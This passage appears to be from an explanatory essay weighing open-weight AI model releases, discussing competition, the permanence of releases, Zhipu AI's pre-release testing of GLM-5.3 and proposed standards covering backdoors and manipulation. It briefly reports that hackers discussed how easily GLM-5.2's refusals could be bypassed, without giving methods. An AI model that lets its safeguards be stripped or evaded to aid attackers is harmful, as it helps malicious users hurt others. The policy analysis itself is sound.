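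Open weights also support competition, because customers can switch between hosts of the same model. This limits the power a few companies have over who can use AI and for what. The benefit is smaller for a model such as Kimi K3, because few organisations can afford to run it.

The main argument for restriction is that a release is permanent. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but they conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). These discussions are some evidence that malicious users are interested, but they don't show how many attacks followed.

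Just Security proposes standards that would apply to open and closed models from any country, covering weaknesses such as hidden backdoors and susceptibility to manipulation. It argues that, on current evidence, no Chinese model would come close to passing. Such standards could help a business choose a safe model, but they would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker has no reason to use a certified model or to leave its safeguards in place.

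Zhipu AI has told its critics that it tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners before publishing the weights. That is better than releasing a model without notice, but a longer delay would have done defenders little harm if the partners included the people who maintain important software. If a delay proves unnecessary, the developer can still publish the weights, which it can't take back if they prove harmful.

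This argument for caution is strongest for large models that add a dangerous capability nobody could previously get without safeguards. It is much weaker for today's models that fit on a gaming GPU. Anyone who wanted to misuse one could usually get better results from a larger open-weight model on a rented server, so restricting the smaller model would prevent little harm while depriving users of privacy and offline access.
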